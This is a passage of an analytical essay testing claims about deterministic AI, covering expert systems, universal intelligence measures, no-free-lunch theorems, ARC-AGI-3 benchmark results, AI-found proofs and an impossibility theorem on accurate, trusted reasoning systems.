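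He allows two exceptions: intelligent adversaries, and problems where working out the better method would cost more than it saves. In *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (2008), he takes on a case where mathematicians had apparently proved that randomness helps. A program has to make a series of yes-or-no predictions with advice from n experts. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and each mistake halves that expert's weight. The deterministic version follows whichever answer has more weight behind it. The random version picks each answer with a probability equal to its share of the weight. If the best expert makes m mistakes, the proven limits are:

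- deterministic: at most 2.41 × (m + log₂ n) mistakes
- random: at most 1.39m + 2 ln n mistakes on average

With 16 experts and m = 10, these limits come to about 34 and 19. Yudkowsky replied that they describe the worst case, where the questions might as well come from someone who can predict everything the program does except its random draws. If that person also knew the random numbers, the better limit would no longer hold. Yudkowsky expected the deterministic version to do better on ordinary problems. For example, suppose the answer with 75% of the weight is right 75% of the time. Always choosing it gives 75% correct, while choosing it at random 75% of the time gives only 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%. One reader simulated independent experts and found that the random version did worse on average.

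The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in the comments, agreeing that randomness never helps on average once the probabilities of the inputs are known, but saying that it provably helps in the worst case. In his example, a quarter of the bits in a long string are 1s, all in the left half or all in the right half, and a program must find out which half. If the string has a million bits, any deterministic program must check 250,001 of them in the worst case, because someone who knows the order in which it checks them can put 0s in the first 250,000 places. A program that checks places at random finds a 1 after about four checks on average, wherever the 1s are.

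Yudkowsky thought "worst case" was a misleading name for a situation with an adversary who can read everything except the random bits. Aaronson accepted the description but not the conclusion, saying that theorists analyse the worst case because they don't presume to know which inputs a program will receive. Readers added that bad inputs often occur without an adversary. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, repeatedly picks one item and splits the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after. Sorted lists are very common, but they are a worst case for quicksort if it always picks the first item. It then makes about 500 billion comparisons on a sorted list of a million items, compared with about 25 million if it picks at random.

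Aaronson has the stronger argument for novel domains, where by definition the designers don't know what the inputs will be like. Yudkowsky would replace randomness with knowledge, which the designers may not have. But this doesn't show that determinism itself limits a system. Quicksort that picks its pivots using a fixed random seed is deterministic, and it handles sorted lists well because a sorted list has no connection with the seed. Only someone who knew the seed, or very bad luck, would produce a list that makes it slow.

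The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to estimate what neural networks will do through better analysis instead of random sampling. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions to hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability of 10⁻¹⁸ by sampling alone would take around 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately, using about 3 million samples in total, and multiply the results.

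ARC has since developed a method that beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it often took longer to run because the code was unoptimised. The method works only for networks with random weights, so for now sampling is the practical choice for any useful network.

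### What expert systems could and couldn't do

The capability claim is much more plausible if "deterministic" means rule-based. From the 1970s, researchers built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and writing down their knowledge as rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this".

Some rule-based systems worked very well. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers developed in the 1970s, used about 500 rules to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. In a test published in 1979, eight specialists judged treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, while the ratings for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

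MYCIN could not handle problems its rules did not cover. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, pointed out in 1984 that if a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines, the program would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The patient would die from loss of fluid before the drug killed the bacteria. MYCIN had no rules about dehydration, or about patients dying before a treatment has time to work. A doctor would notice the problem at once, and McCarthy argued that the program was useful only to someone with that common sense.

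XCON shows how much work it takes to maintain such a system. The computer manufacturer DEC used it to check customers' orders and work out which parts each machine needed. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, it was saving DEC about $40 million a year by 1986. But DEC kept releasing new products, which the existing rules didn't cover. XCON began with fewer than 1,000 rules. Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that by 1987 it had about 6,200, and that about half of them changed every year. Rules also affect one another, and 6,200 rules form more than 19 million pairs. This is the brittleness that Valiant describes, and it occurred in a domain about as orderly as any in real business.

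### Cyc

Douglas Lenat thought the way to fix brittleness was to write down common sense as well. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to encode everyday knowledge in logic, for example that people die only once and that a glass of water should be carried upright. A system that failed in its own specialty could then fall back on general knowledge, as McCarthy's doctor would.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years of work. By the time he died in 2023, it contained tens of millions of statements and had taken roughly 2,000 person-years. It had found some uses, such as turning medical researchers' questions into database searches at the Cleveland Clinic. But it never reached Lenat's goal of knowing enough to learn the rest by reading.

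Project Halo, funded by the investment company Vulcan, tested systems on unfamiliar questions more fairly than most projects. Three teams, including Lenat's company, had a few months to encode 70 pages of a chemistry syllabus for advanced high-school students. Their systems then sat an exam with questions the teams had never seen. In 2004 the organisers reported that all three performed about as well as the median student. So systems with hand-written rules can answer new questions in a subject that people have encoded. However, the encoding cost about $10,000 a page and did not improve the systems' ability to answer biology questions.

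### Rules that win games

Board games suit hand-written programs far better, because a game's rules completely describe its world. In 2007, after 18 years of computation, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers (draughts on an 8 × 8 board). They worked out the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start of the game until every line they needed reached one of those positions. They found that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. The computation proves that their deterministic, rule-based program, Chinook, can never lose, which is stronger evidence than any number of victories.

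Chess has far too many positions for such a proof, but hand-written programs became superhuman at it. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, using a formula for judging positions that its developers had worked out with help from grandmasters. The leading engine, Stockfish, used a hand-written formula until 2020, though computers had tuned the numbers in it. By then no human had a realistic chance against Stockfish.

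In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions. They reported that the new version won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the old one. So even in a fixed domain with exact rules, a learned formula was better than those programmers had refined for decades. If the rule for moving knights changed, a programmer would have to edit either version before it could play a legal game.

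### Games the programmers had never seen

*General game playing* removes that limitation. In competitions that Stanford University's Michael Genesereth and colleagues started in 2005, the programmers don't know which games their programs will play. Each program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game in a logical language just before the match, has a few minutes to prepare, and then plays without human help.

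CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007, 2008 and 2012. It used the rules to find the legal moves, then simulated large numbers of games to the end and favoured the moves that led to the best results. The simulated moves were mostly random at first and shifted towards better ones as results came in. Its programmers did not have to specify what a good position looked like in the new game. They wrote its method by hand, and with a fixed seed and a fixed number of simulations it would also be deterministic in the strict sense.

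General game-playing programs are the clearest counterexample to the claim that deterministic architectures are inadequate in novel domains, but they cover a narrow kind of novelty. Their designers knew that the task would be a game with exact rules, a finite number of positions and a score at the end. The rules also gave the programs a perfect simulator, which nobody has for a new disease or a foreign market. General programs are also much weaker at chess than programs built for chess.

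### Rules combined with search and learning

*Program synthesis* seeks similar flexibility by searching for a program that fits a few examples. Microsoft's Flash Fill, in Excel since 2013, does this for text. After a user gives one or two examples, such as typing "J. Smith" next to "John Smith", it finds a rule that fits and fills in the rest of the column. It can handle formats that its designers never thought of, but only if some combination of their hand-written building blocks produces the result. Abstract visual puzzles are further from any designer's expectations. A search through combinations of hand-written image operations won a 2020 contest on such puzzles by solving about a fifth of the hidden tasks.

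Rule-based and learned approaches have been more closely matched on geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) combines a hand-written engine, which derives everything it can from a diagram, with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw when the engine gets stuck. Systems that combine learned and rule-based parts are called *neuro-symbolic*. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems, while the engine alone solved 14, so the learned part appeared to supply the insight.

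Later work weakened that conclusion by showing that these problems required less learning than people had thought. Shiven Sinha and colleagues (2024) solved 21 of the 30 with no learned part by adding an algebraic method from the 1970s to the engine. In 2025, Boyan Duan and colleagues solved 28 with hand-written guidelines for choosing the extra points. But all 30 are problems in plane geometry, which has a complete set of axioms, and Duan's team wrote its guidelines after years of studying such problems. Like the unusual chess opening and unlike the rash, these problems are unfamiliar inputs rather than a novel domain.

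Learned systems have produced the most striking recent results. The 722 manuscripts in the collection Fortnow describes solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, less than a tenth of the problems OpenAI gave its AI. No hand-written program has a comparable record. Rules still play a part in this work, because Lean's kernel has checked some of the proofs the learned system found, including one of the unique games conjecture, which had been open since 2002.

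### A poor record or an impossibility?

It is probably impossible to prove that explicit rules can't handle novel domains, because a trained network can itself be written out as explicit rules. The rules would list all the network's numbers and give instructions for multiplying and adding them, and following them would produce exactly the same behavior. Expert systems and Cyc were limited by the difficulty people have in working out such rules themselves, not by the rules being explicit.

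The line between hand-written rules and learned systems is also too blurry to support the argument, because people write learning algorithms by hand. A few hundred lines of code can train a small language model. Those lines contain no knowledge of chemistry or chess, only a procedure for adjusting numbers to fit data. Hand-written rules of this kind have done better in unfamiliar domains than any other kind, because they let the system learn the content from data.

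As a description of rule-based systems so far, the capability claim is well supported. In fifty years, hand-written knowledge has carried over to new tasks mainly where someone could describe the task exactly, as in general game playing. It has failed, or taken too much work to maintain, where cases kept arising that no one had written down. Yampolskiy's phrase "in practice" fits this evidence. His word "inadequate" is also fair, but it describes the rules people have managed to write, and learned systems have begun to write rules themselves. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch used a language model to write and improve short programs for an old problem in combinatorics, finding large sets of points with no three in a line. One of the programs built a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, while the largest that mathematicians had found had 496. The finished program is a few lines of ordinary,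 deterministic code that a person can read.

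## How could a system be shown to be superintelligent in a novel domain?

The most ambitious approach would be to prove that a system is superintelligent in a domain before it is used there. Such a proof needs a definition of intelligence that covers domains nobody has thought of yet.

### A score over every environment

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of this kind, informally describing intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In the paper's simplest example, the environment tosses two coins each round and the agent earns a dollar by guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that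 guess wins only 18% of rounds, while guessing two heads wins 81%. An agent that notices the bias and changes its guess does well in both environments.

The formal measure adds up an agent's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment whose program is 10 bits longer has about a thousandth of the weight. Simple environments dominate the score, but every computable environment contributes to it, including those that would be novel domains for us.

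In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score on the best-known formal measure of general ability. AIXI considers every program that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to shorter ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines it as a function from past experience to a single action, and any fixed rule can settle ties, so AIXI can be fully deterministic. Random choices can't raise an agent's score on this measure, because an agent that picks among several plans at random gets the average of their scores. Taken literally, Yampolskiy's claim that deterministic architectures are inadequate conflicts with this measure.

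AIXI is not computable, so nobody can build it. Leike and Hutter show that computable agents can come as close to its score as desired. One way is to store AIXI's first moves in a table and do anything afterwards, when the remaining rewards count for little. But even if the environment had only two possible responses to each move, a table for 100 moves would need more than 10³⁰ entries, and there is no general procedure for filling it in. Legg and Veness (2011) also point out, in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, that computers can only approach the score's value in the limit, which makes a practical test difficult to build.

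### Whose simplicity?

A program's length depends on the programming language, or formally on the *reference machine* that runs it. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit difference changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Leike and Hutter show that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. In one example, they choose a machine that gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, in which the first action determines whether the agent earns the maximum reward forever or nothing. Every agent that takes the right first action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, whatever else it can do. They also prove that for any computable agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI built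 for one reference machine can score close to the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a definition of "natural" that would exclude them. One could require short translations to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose that machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the preference for simplicity that motivates the weights. A proof that a system had a high score would therefore convince only people who already accepted the weights.

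AIXI may never explore enough to discover that its initial assumptions are wrong. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling as a remedy, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its estimated probability, and acts on it for a while. Randomness is therefore useful in unfamiliar surroundings, though here too a fixed seed should usually work just as well. However, Leike and Hutter note that one agent guaranteed to explore enough has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be harmful or dangerous.

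### Why a general proof is impossible

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a limit that doesn't depend on the choice of weights. He considered predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next bit. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data.

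Even so, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. For example, a predictor that first guesses 0 and then always expects the last bit to repeat is wrong every time on the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …. A program can defeat any other predictor by running it and outputting the opposite of each prediction. If the predictor is random, the program can estimate which bit it is less likely to choose and output that one, so the predictor does hardly better than a coin toss.

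Some predictors can learn every sequence up to a given complexity n, where complexity means the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the sequence. But any such predictor must itself have a complexity of roughly n or more. For any predictor, a program made of the predictor's own code and a few extra lines can produce a sequence that the predictor fails to learn. That sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, yet its complexity must be above n if the predictor learns everything up to n.

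Legg then showed that when n is large, nobody can prove that any particular predictor has this power:

1. Write a program that searches through all the proofs in some formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The program then outputs p.
2. The search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it needs only the number n, and writing down a million takes just 20 bits.
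3. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a short description of p, so p would have low complexity.
4. But p must have a complexity of roughly n or more. For large n this is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds and no such proof exists.

Legg puts the limit at around n = 1,000 bits, which is only 125 bytes. The result also applies to agents that act to earn rewards, because they have to predict which actions will earn rewards.

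If "shown" means proved in advance and in full generality, Legg's theorem supports Yampolskiy's conclusion that nobody can show a deterministic system to be superintelligent. But the theorem applies equally to random and learned systems, so it gives no reason to single out deterministic ones.

The theorem also concerns a much stronger ability than superintelligence, which only requires outperforming humans. If human brains are computable, there is also a computable sequence that no human expert could learn to predict. No practical process would produce the sequences that make prediction so hard. Legg proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can compute within 2ⁿ steps, once n is large enough. That predictor would be far too slow to use, but its existence means the theorem doesn't rule out proofs about more realistic domains.

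### No free lunch

Any such proof would still need an assumption about what the domains are like. Suppose a system has to sort four objects into two classes, 0 and 1, and is given the correct labels for three of them. If all 16 ways of labelling the four objects are equally likely, the fourth label is as likely to be 0 as 1, whatever the first three were. Every method, including a coin toss, then has a 50% chance of getting the fourth label right.

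This is a small case of a *no-free-lunch theorem*. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version with k possible labels, where every assignment of labels to inputs is equally likely. Every algorithm then has an expected error rate of (k − 1)/k on inputs it hasn't seen. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) defends leaving out the training examples, arguing that the ability to reproduce them is usually not the one we care about.

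The common claim that these theorems rule out a general-purpose learner is weak because it relies on the assumption that every labelling is equally likely, which makes past experience worthless as evidence. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* points out that, under this assumption, a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years is just as likely to be green tomorrow. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) concludes that learning is possible only if we exclude such artificial cases. Human experts would also do no better than chance in such a world, so nothing could be superintelligent there.

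The theorems show that proving superior performance requires assuming some regularity in the domain, much as proving safety requires assuming a world model. That assumption is hard to justify in advance for a novel domain, where nobody has yet seen the system work, so the evidence has to come from its performance.

### Games nobody has played before

High scores on familiar tasks don't necessarily show that a system can handle new ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that enough built-in knowledge or practice can make a system highly skilled at almost any task without giving it that ability. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are.

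François Chollet designed the ARC visual puzzles to measure this. A search through hand-written operations won the 2020 contest on these puzzles. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released a third version made up of small computer games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and players need only basic ideas such as solid objects, gravity and symmetry.

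The designers also tested the games for novelty by writing programs to solve them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people completed. Of the 135 games, 110 are secret.

The AI's score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *h* is the number of moves taken by a typical person who completes the level and *a* is the number taken by the AI. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the person therefore scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An AI that takes fewer moves than the person gets a small bonus, but the total can't exceed 100%.

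Scores rose quickly. The table combines the foundation's launch results with later figures from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). A dash means these sources give no score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard set-up | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
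| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the current standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The *provider adapter* also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits this surrounding software, or *harness*, with the higher score, and reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. The criticism seems too strong, because letting a model remember its own thoughts, as people playing the games can, is very different from coaching it.

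Coaching distorts scores. With a harness that researchers had built around a few of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% with a harness that has models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens in the game. But that score is self-reported and covers only the public games, which are easier.

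### What the scores leave out

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as ordinary people. It isn't evidence of superintelligence, because the test compares the machine with a typical member of the public and caps the score at 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that a test built so narrowly around one class of puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

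It is also unclear how novel the games still were by September. The public games had been available for months, and companies could have trained models on imitations of them. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles. When it tested Gemini 3 on them, the model's reasoning used the puzzles' standard numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the name of the test. If developers did something similar with ARC-AGI-3, playing such games would no longer be a novel domain, even though each secret game would still be unfamiliar. The March scores, which were all below 1%, came closest to measuring performance on a first encounter.

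A test of novelty therefore becomes less useful as developers get to know it, so testers have to keep inventing new ones. Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

The results favour learning over hand-written rules, but they don't favour random systems over deterministic ones, since a fixed seed could have produced the same runs. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the previous version, at a tiny fraction of the usual cost. The winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on that version's private puzzles.

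But the best learned systems now write explicit rules. ARC Prize noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game's mechanics into logical rules, using a shorthand it had invented. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs without internet access and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the hypotheses it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

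### Answers that are easier to check than to find

People can often show that a system is better than every human without being as good as the system themselves, because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. For example, someone using trial division to find the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 may have to try 22 primes before reaching 83, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes a single multiplication. Each extra pair of digits makes the search roughly ten times longer, while the multiplication takes only slightly more work.

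A judge can confirm an ability that the judge lacks. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) retells a textbook example in which a colour-blind person holds two wallets and a friend says that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person hides the wallets, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks which is which. If the wallets looked the same to the friend, each answer would have a 50% chance of being right, and the chance of 20 correct answers in a row would be less than one in a million. The test works even if the friend answers deterministically, as long as the friend can't predict the swaps.

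*Interactive proofs* extend this idea to mathematical claims that the judge couldn't work out alone. Carlson wants to use them to verify safety, but concedes that someone would first have to express safety in a form the method can handle, which is the specification problem again. Capability is easier to verify because a claim to be able to do something comes with an obvious test.

### What the solutions to open problems show

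Mathematical proofs are the clearest case of answers that are easier to check than to find, and in 2026 AI systems produced proofs that people had sought for decades. One disproved the *polynomial Hirsch conjecture*, which is about shapes with flat faces in any number of dimensions. On a cube, which has six faces, a path of at most three edges joins any two corners. The conjecture was that in every such shape the shortest path between two corners is no longer than some fixed power of the number of faces and dimensions. OpenAI released the disproof on 24 November, and Sophie Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that the proof checker Lean accepted it. Lean's kernel only checks proofs and cannot find them, yet it can confirm a result that no human who tried had managed to prove.

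In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work it relied on.

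OpenAI's systems solved fewer than a tenth of the problems they tried, but human mathematicians had not solved any of them, so the systems can't have memorised the solutions. This is about as direct a demonstration of superhuman ability as possible, and more impressive than superhuman play in a fixed game, because each problem needs a new argument.

But a new problem can belong to a familiar domain, such as mathematics. Models train on an enormous amount of mathematics, and proof checkers can determine exactly which attempts succeed. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models can automate a domain under two conditions: the training data contains enough knowledge of it, and there is an exact test of correctness. A novel domain fails the first condition by definition and may fail the second.

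GPT-5.6 Sol's success on open problems was a poor guide to how it would do in an unfamiliar setting. It had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines, before it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish in minutes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows that the low score was partly due to the test's set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning between moves. But even three times 7.8% is far below the human baseline. Later models closed most of that gap within months.

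Showing superintelligence would therefore take results from many domains. Suppose testers listed many domains that were new to the system and picked 60 at random. If the system clearly beat the best human in all 60, they could say with 95% confidence that it would do so in at least 95% of the listed domains (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). The arithmetic is the same as for 60 safety tests without a failure, but the result is far more useful here because "virtually all domains" allows some exceptions, unlike "always 100% safe". The result would depend on which domains were listed, just as the Legg–Hutter score depends on the reference machine, but people can inspect a list and argue about what it leaves out.

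### When there is no answer key

Many important domains have no equivalent of a proof checker that could confirm that a legal judgment was right or an economic policy was the best available. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This may be partly because developers can train models most effectively on tasks where a computer can mark the answers. But good performance is also harder to recognise when there is no answer key, so a system could be superhuman at an open-ended task without anyone being able to show it.

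One partial solution is to check whether a system's answers are consistent with each other. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of rain with strong wind, at least one of the figures is wrong, and this is clear without waiting to see tomorrow's weather. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied tests of this kind to chess, forecasting and law. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse as well as better over time. An AI judge refused a defendant bail, then granted it when the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

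Consistency tests can expose a system's mistakes, but passing them doesn't show that it is superintelligent. A program that gives every team in a league the same chance of winning is perfectly consistent, even though its forecasts use no information about the teams. Failing a test doesn't rule out superhuman ability either, since a chess engine can occasionally produce contradictory evaluations and still beat every human.

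Outcomes provide stronger evidence when testers can wait for them. Suppose a system gets 80% of yes-or-no forecasts right and the best human gets 70%. If the two make mistakes independently, testers need about 300 questions for an 80% chance of confirming the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. That takes a few weeks if the questions are about next week's weather, but if they are about the next ten years, developers will have replaced the system long before the answers arrive. Testers can ask about past events instead, but only if they are sure the training data contains nothing from after the forecast date.

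Advice is harder to judge than forecasts, because people see only what happened after the choice they made. If a patient recovers on the treatment an AI recommended, they might also have recovered on the doctor's choice. A randomised trial deals with this by following the AI's advice for some patients and the doctors' for others, and it works even if nobody understands the AI's reasons. But a trial needs many similar cases. A government can test an AI's plan for traffic lights at 100 randomly chosen junctions, but it can't test an AI's proposed constitution this way, because it can adopt only one constitution at a time.

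## Does a guarantee of safety cost capability?

Yampolskiy argues that guaranteeing safety reduces capability. In his 2020 paper he calls capability and control a "conjugate pair", like position and momentum in physics, where pinning down one more precisely leaves the other less certain. On this view, getting a more capable AI means accepting less control over it. He treats narrow AI services as one possible trade-off, in which people keep control by giving up generality. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, he gives a popular version of the argument. He says more capable AI can do more to protect people but is also more autonomous, and so more dangerous to them, and that the best they can hope for is an equilibrium.

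The analogy doesn't establish that every guarantee reduces capability, or by how much. Some guarantees clearly do. The CIFAR-10 network with certified training at the larger radius labelled only 57% of ordinary test photographs correctly, while good networks with ordinary training get more than 95%. Other guarantees have no effect when the program runs. For example, proving that a sorting program works doesn't make it any slower.

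### An answer the system can't give

The closest thing to a proof of Yampolskiy's claim comes from Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no AI system can have three properties at once. They first called two of these "safety" and "AGI", then chose more modest names for the 2026 conference version, *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*:

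- *Accuracy* means that the system never gives a wrong answer, though it may answer "don't know".
- *Trust* means that some group of people assumes the system is accurate, whether because of a proof, because of tests or for some other reason.
- *Human-level reasoning* means that whenever a person can solve a problem and prove the solution correct, the system has at least some chance of solving it too.

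The main example is the task of deciding whether a program always halts. Take a deterministic system A that always finishes and gives one of three answers: "always halts", "doesn't always halt" or "don't know". Someone writes a program G that runs A on G's own text. If A answers "always halts", G loops forever. If A gives any other answer, G stops at once. The proof then goes:

1. If A answered "always halts", G would loop forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
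2. So A gives one of the other answers, and G stops at once. G does always halt.
3. The answer "doesn't always halt" would be wrong too, so A must answer "don't know".
4. Anyone who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that G always halts. A person has therefore solved a problem that A can't solve, and A is not a human-level reasoner.

This argument uses the same trick as the halting theorem, as does Pérez-Acle's program that searches for its own safety certificate. Panigrahy and Sharan add the role of trust. Steps 1 and 2 show only that G halts *if* A is accurate, but a person who trusts A may assume that A is accurate.

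The full proof also covers systems that make random choices or might never finish. It uses a *trace*, a complete record of one run of A. The new program takes a program P and a trace T as input. If T is a genuine record of A concluding that P always halts, the new program runs P on the pair (P, T) and returns P's output with "Not" in front. Otherwise it returns 0. If A is accurate, the new program always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly judged to halt.

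Suppose that some run of A concluded that this new program always halts. Given its own text and the record of that run, the program would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So no run of A, however improbable, can reach that conclusion. The theorem applies to both random and deterministic systems, so it doesn't support the distinction Yampolskiy's argument draws between them.

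The 2026 version extends the result to harm. A now determines whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful. G does something harmful if A classifies it as harmless, and something harmless otherwise. If A is accurate, G is harmless, but A can never classify it as harmless. This version assumes that A always finishes and does nothing harmful while it runs.

### How much capability the theorem takes away

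Under these definitions, a single unsolved problem is enough to stop a system from counting as a human-level reasoner. Suppose an AI proved every open conjecture in mathematics, cured most diseases and answered "don't know" only about programs that consult it. It would greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains and still not qualify. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their results concern the worst case and that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that programs that call an AI system may become common as such systems become general-purpose, but a program that calls a system is much less unusual than one that does the opposite of whatever the system predicts.

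People don't meet this standard individually either. One example is the sentence "Alice will never say that this sentence is true". If Alice said it was true, she would be saying something false, so if she never says anything false, she never says it. The sentence is then true, and Bob, who trusts Alice, can say so. Alice can follow this argument as well as Bob can, so he isn't a better reasoner than she is. Similarly, A could safely output "if I am accurate, G always halts", which is all a person can prove about G without assuming that A is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

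The theorem no longer applies if human-level reasoning is required on nearly every problem instead of every problem, but it may still apply if the accuracy requirement is weakened. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that may answer "halts" with some probability p, provided that the program's true chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. Their counterexample is a program that estimates p by running the system many times on the program's own code. It then loops forever if the estimate is above one half and halts if it is below.

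If p is above one half, the program halts with a probability of at most 1%, but the rule requires at least 25%. If p is between zero and one half, the program halts with a probability of at least 99%, but the rule allows at most 75%. If p is exactly one half, the program will probably keep estimating forever, and the system is wrong again. The system can obey the rule only by answering "don't know" every time, and then the program halts with a probability of at least 99%. Tolerating this kind of error doesn't remove the gap, although the gap still concerns only programs built for the purpose.

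Accuracy is also very different from safety. A chatbot is accurate if it correctly explains how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and inaccurate if it gets the date of a battle wrong. A system that answers "don't know" to everything is perfectly accurate. Many systems whose safety matters, such as the controller of a water tank, don't answer questions at all. Panigrahy and Sharan note that safety has many aspects beyond their definition. Their theorem matters most for plans that rely on one AI to judge every other program, and it doesn't rule out proving that a particular system stays within particular limits.

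### One system proposes, another checks

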